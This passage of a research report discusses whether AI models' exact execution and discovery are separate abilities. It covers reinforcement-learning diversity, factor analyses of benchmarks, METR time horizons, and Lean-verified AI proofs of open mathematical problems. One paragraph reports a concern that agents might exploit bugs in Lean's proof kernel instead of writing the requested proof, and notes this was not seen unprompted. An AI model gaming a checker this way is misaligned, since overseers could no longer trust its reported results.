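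This seems to contradict the bouncing-ball result, where models combined skills without examples of the combination. The results probably differ because Qwen3-4B had been trained on a great deal of ordinary code, in which programmers routinely combine parts, while the grid language was unfamiliar. If so, reinforcement learning can draw out a way of combining skills that a model has already seen but does not easily produce a new one. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that use a computer's command line. Reinforcement learning changed how the agents chose and combined skills but added few new ones.

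### How training can lose rare solutions

Loss of diversity is the main way in which training for reliability could reduce a model's capacity for discovery. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training compares each attempt with the group's average. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the attempt receives a weight of

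$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A positive weight makes similar attempts more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. With one success in eight attempts, the success has a weight of about 2.6 and each failure about -0.4. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

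Discovery depends on correct solutions that a model rarely produces, and training can make these even less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calculates that if a correct solution appears in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems strengthens the model's usual approaches. Because the same parameters serve every problem, this can reduce the chance of the rare solution, which may disappear before training ever rewards it. With unlimited attempts, training would strengthen every correct solution, so the loss comes from sampling too few attempts.

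The proposed remedy identifies the problems at risk and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on them. With Qwen2.5-7B, this produced higher single-attempt accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning, and a larger share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The method can preserve only solutions that the original model could produce.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) looked for the same loss in a model's written reasoning. They trained OLMo3-7B only on logic puzzles, first with a stronger model's solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems. A classifier labelled each passage of reasoning by its purpose. In the mathematics solutions, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the number of calculations and doubled the length of the longest unbroken run of setting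 up, calculating and checking. Tentative hypotheses fell by 70%, and backtracking, in which the model abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point, fell by 80%.

The model had become more likely to carry an approach through and less likely to try another. Even so, the share of mathematics problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%, so the gain in execution outweighed the loss of variety. Maniparambil and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with a bonus for correct solutions containing steps to which the earlier model would have assigned a low probability. Backtracking returned to its previous level, the runs of calculation became shorter, and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose to 36%.

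| Training of OLMo3-7B | Familiar puzzles, one attempt (average of four types) | Hard mathematics, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 57% | 36% |

The evidence in the last two rows is too weak to establish a double dissociation, although one training method did better on familiar puzzles and the other on unfamiliar mathematics. The model with the bonus solved 16 mathematics problems that the other missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The model with the bonus also did better on two of the four types of puzzle. Both tests require search as well as exact work. Only 3 of the 24 successful solutions to those 16 problems showed the patterns of changing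 course that the bonus was meant to preserve.

Variety in the training examples may be a better remedy. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected two sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with similar sequences of steps and one with widely varied sequences. They trained a copy of OLMo3-7B on each set and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. The copy trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 puzzles that the other missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved.

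Such an advantage may begin before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues examined a different pair of OLMo3-7B copies at that stage, trained on another pool of solutions. The copy trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy, but it produced a mixture of right and wrong answers on 35 of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 30 for the other copy. Only such mixtures provide a training signal in this kind of reinforcement learning. In tests with Qwen3 models, varied examples also improved single-attempt accuracy, so variety need not reduce reliability. Zhang and colleagues also retested OMEGA's combined-skill problems with a small Qwen3 model. It solved more of them when its training examples came from five other models instead of one, regardless of how many attempts it had.

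### The direction of transfer and the limits of small models

Practice improves execution more readily than discovery partly because training rewards correct final answers. In the simple model of creative work described earlier, an attempt succeeds only if the idea is right and the AI then completes every step. Each rewarded solution contains many correct steps, so training strengthens exact execution on almost every problem the AI can solve. Training can strengthen a rare idea only after the AI has produced it and carried it through without an error.

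Transfer in the other direction, from discovery to exact execution, is largely untested. None of these experiments trained a model to find new methods and then gave it a long, fully specified procedure. The nearest evidence is that thinking models, which developers train mainly on hard problems, succeed at Sinha and colleagues' running totals. OLMo3-7B also carried out longer runs of calculation after training on puzzles. But hard problems with checkable answers involve much exact work, so the improvement may come from practice at execution rather than discovery.

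All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used program-generated problems. Much larger models have since solved open problems, including the internal Anthropic model that found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm, so OMEGA's near-zero scores can't reflect a limit on language models in general. But a solved problem doesn't show which part of a model's training made the difference, and the test that Yue and colleagues used is hard to apply at this scale. At 14 million tokens per attempt, 256 attempts at one problem by an earlier version of the model would take about 3.6 billion tokens and would probably still miss a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

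A group of attempts that all fail teaches a large model nothing, just as with a small one, provided that developers use the same kind of training. A stronger model solves harder problems at least occasionally and can learn from them, but some problems remain too hard for it to learn from. It is uncertain how much size alone raises this limit. Ma and Anand found that, with the same 100 two-step examples, success on the grid programs rose only from 17% for a model with 4 billion parameters to 25% for one with 32 billion. With 250 examples, the 4-billion model reached 30%.

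## Comparisons across many models and over time

Few researchers can afford to train a very large model several times to see which of its abilities change. But scores for finished models are plentiful, and researchers can also use them to look for separate abilities.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden quantities that could account for many test scores. The scores below are invented, for two tests of fidelity and two of discovery.

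| Model | Long sums | Long protocol | New proofs | New algorithms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 24 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 34 | 36 | 46 | 44 | 40 |
| C | 56 | 54 | 64 | 66 | 60 |
| D | 84 | 86 | 76 | 74 | 80 |

The scores in every column rise from A to D, so a single number for each model, such as its average, predicts all four of its scores fairly well. A general factor is such a number. Here it accounts for about 95% of the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around each test's average.

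A second factor would show up as a pattern in what remains after subtracting each model's average from its scores. Model A is left with +6 and +4 on the fidelity tests and -6 and -4 on the discovery tests. Model D's remainders have the same signs as A's, and B's and C's have the opposite signs. Because the two fidelity remainders have the same sign in every model, a second factor, fidelity relative to discovery, accounts for nearly all of the other 5%. If the remainders followed no pattern, they would just be noise.

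The 5% figure depends on which models are in the sample. If the four averages were 47, 49, 51 and 53 and the remainders stayed the same, the difference between fidelity and discovery would account for about 81% of the variance. A dominant general factor may therefore only reflect a sample that includes both very weak and very strong models.

### The evidence for a single dimension

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and a statistical test did not support adding a second. The tests' correlations with this factor, called loadings, ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two tests in which agents act over many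 steps, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, had loadings of 0.83 and 0.82. Squared, these loadings mean that the factor accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in each. The rest could be noise or skills specific to each test, but the two agent tests didn't form a factor of their own.

The choice of tests partly determines this result. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models visual pattern puzzles from a well-known intelligence test, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. In another of their tests, the model must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. When the weaker models played with pictures of cards, they made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one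 that the feedback had already excluded. This is a small example of discovering something and then failing to apply it, though misread pictures may explain some of the errors.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general dimension using principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The second accounted for 7% and separated GSM8K (school word problems) and HumanEval (short programs) from MATH (competition problems) and GPQA. Krakauer calls the first pair execution and the second reasoning, which sounds like the distinction between fidelity and discovery.

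The resemblance is probably superficial. None of the five benchmarks requires a long procedure or the discovery of anything new, and the two in the execution group are simply easier. A single ability could produce the same component, because a middling model does well on easy tests and badly on hard ones, while very weak and very strong models do about equally on both. The second component also accounts for only about a third as much variance as a single test contributes, and researchers usually discard components that account for less than one test's worth.

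Krakauer also divided the models by release date. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when thinking models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialize, but four models are too few to establish this. The best models were also close to full marks on several of these tests by then, which narrows the range of scores. As in the invented table, a narrower range would shrink the general factor even if no model had specialized.

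### A possible factor for keeping track

The largest of these studies comes closest to finding a dimension of fidelity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of question from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is mostly a proxy for size.

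Kearns then rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way scores level off near the top, and added model size to the analysis. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But rescaling without adding size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split doesn't show that the original factor was only size. A simpler check in the same thesis, which removed the effect of size from the correlations between kinds of question, is more informative. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the tendency for models to be good or bad at everything, but much of it remains.

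The third factor was strongest on questions that require several steps and keeping track of changes, such as who holds which object after a series of swaps. A factor for similar questions also appeared in the ordinary analysis, with 16% of the shared variance, so it doesn't depend on the rescaling. It may still reflect difficulty, because only the largest models scored well on it. None of the 19 kinds of question requires a discovery, so the study can't show whether models that are better at keeping track of changes are also better at discovery.

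### Creativity across 83 models

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models, mostly with reasoning switched off, on 67 sets of creative tasks in six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six areas, so a model that was good at one kind of creative task was usually good at the others.

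Overall creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with scores on a reasoning test, which used analogies between strings of letters in scrambled alphabets, and at 0.62 with scores on a general knowledge test. Among 42 models of known size, creativity correlated at 0.69 with total parameters but only 0.37 with the parameters used for each token, which in many designs are a small part of the total. Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from both. They also still found a creativity factor after removing the part of each score that was predictable from results on the letter puzzles.

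That is a weaker result than it sounds. Letter puzzles are one narrow test, and removing their influence leaves most of a model's general ability in the data. On a broader index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work, the correlation with creativity was 0.77. Humanity's Last Exam had the same correlation with the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, and nobody regards doing well on that exam as a separate ability. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and methods.)

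In a second, more damaging check, Beaty and colleagues gave 80 of the models five creative tasks that people had also done, and scored the answers for novelty and variety. The correlation between these scores and those on the main creativity test was 0.56, about the same as between creativity and the letter puzzles. Two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. Ministral 8B, a small model, ranked 69th on the main test and 3rd on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the main test and last on the five tasks.

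Most of the tasks are also far from scientific discovery. In one, the model lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. In another, it has to work out how to open a jammed drawer in a metal desk using some of the objects available, which include a bottle of water, a paint roller and an ice cube tray. In others, it writes a metaphor, a story or a witty thought about everyday life. In the task closest to research, the model is given the abstract, introduction and conclusion of a scientific paper and suggests future work, but nobody carries out that work to see whether the suggestions were good. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that it remains hard to assess creativity that changes the terms of a problem instead of recombining what is already there.

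The AGC-Bench experiments suggest the same gap. On the five tasks, telling models to be creative raised scores about four times as much as switching on reasoning did, although the two experiments used different groups of models. Such an instruction seems very unlikely to help more than reasoning on an open problem in mathematics. AGC-Bench seems to measure how fluently models produce unusual and acceptable ideas. That skill may help with discovery, but the benchmark leaves out finding out which ideas are true.

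The data allow one indirect comparison between creativity and performance on long tasks. Across 67 models, creativity correlated more strongly with an index of agent tests (0.75) than with an index of mathematics tests (0.53). If anything, this suggests that creative models are also good at work with many steps. The simplest explanation is that newer models are better at both.

### Models with similar mathematics scores

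Comparing models that do equally well on one test removes some of the influence of general ability. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematical work into three parts. Planning means choosing the next step in a partly finished solution. Feedback means judging a solution, finding its first error and suggesting a repair. Action means carrying out one isolated operation, such as doing a calculation or translating a theorem into Lean. The table gives some of the scores for these parts beside scores for AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition.

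| Model | AIME 2025 | Planning | Feedback | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 34.2 | 48.3 | 80.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.7 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 84.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 67.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7 have the same competition score, but Gemini is well ahead on feedback and action. Comparing only final answers clearly misses differences between models. But Gemini leads GLM-4.7 on all three parts, and GPT-5.2 leads Gemini on all three, so in both pairs one model could just be better overall.

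Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick show a crossed pattern, with Qwen better at action and Llama better at planning and feedback. If the scores are sound, no single quantity can explain this. But the scores may be unreliable. Qwen3-235B scored 7% on writing a full plan, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 40%. GLM-4.7 got 44% of the isolated calculations right, fewer than Llama 4 Scout, which scored only 10% on AIME 2025. Models that solve hard competition problems can presumably plan and calculate, so they may have lost marks for not giving answers in the required form. Even a reliable crossed result would concern only planning and single operations, since the tests include neither long procedures nor discoveries.

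### Why correlations between tests can mislead

Release dates alone can make unrelated abilities look connected. Among cars built since 1930, the fastest would tend to have the best radios, even though speed and sound quality depend on different parts. Krakauer points out the same problem with language models, since early ones are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Comparing only models of similar size and date would help, but it leaves few to compare.

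Benchmarks also share formats, and a format can affect models' scores differently. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same written pattern puzzles with and without a list of possible answers. Removing the list raised GPT-5's score from 54% to about 61% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 56% to 39%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests can therefore correlate because of their shared format, even if the tests are meant to measure different abilities.

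Even a genuine general factor need not correspond to one ability inside the model. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to theories of human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, each equally important, and every test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will share 49 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 49/70, or 0.7. All the tests would then correlate highly with one another, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though the skills are unrelated.

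The most serious limitation of these studies is their choice of tests. Factor analysis can only find dimensions that the tests cover, and none of the studies included both long, fully specified procedures and problems that require a new and valid result. A useful study would give many models of the same generation at least two tests of each kind. Without such a study, the general factor is not enough to determine whether fidelity and discovery are separate.

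### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress over time is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fit a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to that length of time. A curve of this kind has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

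where $t$ is the time an expert needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The figure is in hours of human work. It doesn't say how long the agent itself can run.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. The faster rate is nearly sevenfold growth a year. Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks, because the older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The tasks were also running out. When the longest horizon was about 12 hours, foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* described the measure as close to its limit, which makes estimates for the best models especially noisy.

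METR has since added longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still growing fast but are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

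Horizons shrink sharply when the work has to be reliable. METR gave GPT-5, now an old model, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The ratio between the two figures is 0.18, which is even further from the 0.32 that Ord's half-life model predicts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is. A rough extrapolation of METR's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute.

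### Why long tasks are hard

Tasks that take a person longer usually involve both more steps and more decisions, and METR's measure doesn't separate the two. In Sinha and colleagues' running totals, by contrast, every extra step was the same kind of addition and the plan never changed. In the simple model of creative work, where an attempt succeeds with probability $q \times p^n$, a longer METR task can both raise the number of steps $n$ and lower the chance of a good idea $q$. A longer horizon could therefore come from making fewer slips, making better decisions, or being better at noticing and fixing mistakes.

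Models may fail on long tasks because of problems with execution, such as compounding errors and self-conditioning. Developers also train models on more short tasks than long ones, so long tasks are less familiar to them. Other possible causes involve judgement and knowledge. Long tasks tend to be less well defined, often require specialized experience, and require the agent to decide how to spend its time and when to abandon an approach that isn't working.

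In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no earlier public model had. It occasionally misinterpreted detailed instructions and so failed to do what the task specified. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR (2026) also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

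Models that rank high on a general scale can still have these problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

### Growth in discovery

No measure of discovery has a record as long as METR's record of time horizons. The closest is TasteVal, which tests skill in choosing experiments. Models' efficiency on it has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That looks slightly faster than the growth in time horizons, but TasteVal measures how much computing a model needs to make progress, while METR measures hours of human work. Counts of solved open problems have also risen, but they depend on how many problems developers attempt and how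 much they spend on each.

In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Because every model failed at this task, it can't show how fast their ability to design tests is growing.

Even with good measures of both abilities, different growth rates would not prove that the two are separate. Suppose one underlying ability, $a$, determines both, with a model's horizon proportional to $a^2$ and its chance of finding a good idea proportional to $a$. Each time $a$ doubles, the horizon becomes four times as long but good ideas only twice as common. Counting limits and METR's horizon both depend partly on exact work, yet they have grown at very different rates. Equal growth would also prove little, since more computing power could improve two separate abilities at the same rate.

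Stronger evidence would be a new model that was better than its predecessor at one ability and worse at the other. Claude Opus 4.7 may be an example. It did much worse than Opus 4.6 on Dai and Fan's counting test, but it came first on AGC-Bench, scoring 0.80 standard deviations above the average model, while Opus 4.6 came 14th with 0.58. A faster version of Opus 4.6 scored 0.66, so differences of about 0.1 may mean little, but Opus 4.7 was ahead of both. If both tests are sound, general ability alone can't explain the two changes. However, AGC-Bench ran with reasoning off and Dai and Fan's test ran with it on. Counting identical items and thinking of unusual uses for a brick are also poor substitutes for exact execution and open-ended discovery.

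## Theorem proving and open mathematical problems

Finding a new proof is a better test of discovery and exact execution than counting or creativity benchmarks, because it requires both. The discovery may be an unfamiliar construction or a way to combine two older methods. The proof must then be completed by a chain of inferences that can run to hundreds of pages, and one false inference can invalidate it.

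### How Lean checks a proof

Errors in long proofs troubled mathematicians well before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians usually finish a proof, find a tiny error, rebuild the argument and then find another. Lean, which first appeared in 2013, lets a computer check proofs for such errors.

On paper, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing $m = a + a$ and $n = b + b$, so that $m + n = (a + b) + (a + b)$. A reader accepts the rearrangement at a glance. In Lean, the writer must justify it too, for example by citing a theorem from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results, or by calling a routine that finds the justification. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against the rules of logic. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points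 out that this is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem states what its author meant to prove. If someone defined "even" wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. People therefore have to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

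The kernel can also contain bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers still encouraged people to write more independent checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

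A proof checker can ensure that each step is correct while a model searches for a proof. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and the proof checker Lean verifies each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A checker can also guide training. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on problems written in Lean, using reinforcement learning to reward the proofs that Lean accepted.

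Checking each part separately makes very long proofs practical. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 175,187 files, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model got each file right half the time. Without a checker, the chance that every file was right would be about one in $10^{52,736}$. With a checker to identify the bad files, the model could rewrite only those, and would need about 350,000 attempts in total. If a file stated something false, no number of attempts would prove it, and the model or a person would have to change the argument.

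### From school competitions to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school students six problems, for which they write proofs over two days. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached the silver-medal standard, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American noted that such proofs run to several pages and that AI systems had failed badly at them until that year. The models could therefore sustain an exact argument for a few pages without a proof checker, though only on problems that people had already solved.

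At about the same time, another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found new results that needed little mathematical argument. It writes programs that construct mathematical objects, and an ordinary program scores the objects. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

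First Proof, a test organized by leading mathematicians, tested exact execution and discovery together by using research problems with no published solutions. In the pilot round in February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems required complete arguments in specialized fields and that only expert review could establish whether the answers were correct. After feedback from experts, OpenAI believed that at least five of the model's answers were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

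The organizers restricted the second round, in June, to publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The grading allowed minor flaws, so some answers were borderline. The best system, IMProofBench, solved six or seven using the same ChatGPT model, but it could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The higher score suggests that outside help matters, but the other models could have contributed ideas as well as corrections.

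A month earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* emphasizes that this was a general-purpose model, not one trained specially for mathematics. The article also describes the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, which was not a possible explanation for the unit-distance result.

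### Ten results in August, 372 in October

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. One result is the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that no sequence of finite ones can approximate in a particular sense. Another concerns colouring the links between every pair of points in a set, using $k$ colours. If there are enough points, some three must be joined by links of the same colour. The smallest number of points that guarantees this is 6 for two colours, and the model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as $k$ increases.

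The order of the work matters for judging fidelity. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 for all ten problems. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and afterwards it translated each argument into Lean. The arguments were therefore sound enough to pass formal checking, although OpenAI doesn't report how many gaps the model had to fill during the translation.

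OpenAI began training a new model on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21, including the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the collection four days later.

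| The October release | |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 (9%) |
| Of these, fully solved | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Resting on a counterexample | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Other proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |

The results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

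Some of the proofs depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is to determine whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The model's proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results in the same release. A fatal error in either would break the proof, so it depends on exact work beyond its own 62 pages.

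### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed, is a good case for seeing how an idea and exact work fit together. The conjecture is about large sets of equations of the form

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

where "mod $p$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. Guess a value for one unknown, and each equation fixes the value of the next. If the guess leads to a contradiction, try another. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, one bad equation can spoil every value that follows it, and nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. The conjecture states that, for a large enough $p$, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard when some choice would satisfy 99%. NP-hard problems are at least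 as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture matters because it implies that the known approximate methods for many practical problems are the best possible.

To prove such a statement, researchers start from a problem already known to be NP-hard and translate it into these equations. Each unknown in the old problem becomes a block of new unknowns that should hold an encoded copy of its value. The translation must be complete, meaning that if the old problem has a solution, the encoded version satisfies almost all the new equations. It must also be sound, meaning that if the old problem has no good solution, no choice of values satisfies more than a few of them. Soundness is usually harder to prove because the proof has to cover every choice of values, including blocks that are not valid encodings.

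The code determines whether both guarantees can hold. The Hadamard code lists the value of every linear function of a message, and the long code lists the value of every function. For a 5-bit message, the Hadamard code has 32 entries and the long code has about 4.3 billion. Earlier attempts based on these two codes got stuck. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a summary by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She identifies the innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". A noise test compares entries at nearby positions, which suits equations with only two unknowns. The model built the code recursively, as a tree.

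Beyond having the idea, the model had to define every level of the code, prove completeness and soundness, and fit the code into the translation. Moshkovitz spent most of several weeks studying the proof with Khot, other specialists and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Her three-hour lecture explained the new code and how it avoids the older codes' limitations, but did not cover the soundness analysis.

The write-up was far worse than the mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz's complaints that the write-up cites earlier work without explaining why it applies, and that readers can't follow it without an AI's help. To find out what the paper proved about one component, she had Astra combine claims scattered through the text. The Lean proof shows that the reasoning is valid, so a model can evidently produce exact reasoning without explaining it clearly.

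### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on October 26, is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time that grows roughly like $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Under the hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to $n$, but here it grows slightly more slowly. The difference is tiny in practice, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 3.7 for a million variables. Anthropic's internal model found the core of its own refutation (described at the start of the report) in the same month. Systems from two companies could therefore make a discovery that most specialists had thought impossible.

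The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from a simple, well-understood set, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, and the hypothesis is that these all lie on the strip's centre line. In August, an Anthropic employee told Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but unexpectedly proved that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line than anyone had shown before, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains.

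In October, OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zeros of the zeta function lie in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. As a result, the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower this limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, ignoring slowly growing factors, the two limits are $10^{14}$ and $10^8$.

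The full proof followed on November 20. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a library of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the proof, played an important part in finding the argument. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account of starting in a simpler setting and then steering the work towards another where combining two ideas seemed possible. Claude contributed a crucial suggestion in the later part of the argument.

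The code's correctness does not depend on anyone's judgment of the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the library and that two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matches the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Sutherland ran one of them in less than 28 minutes.

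Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Without a checker, nobody could have established that a text that long was free of errors. The Riemann proof is therefore excellent evidence of what people, a model and a checker can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

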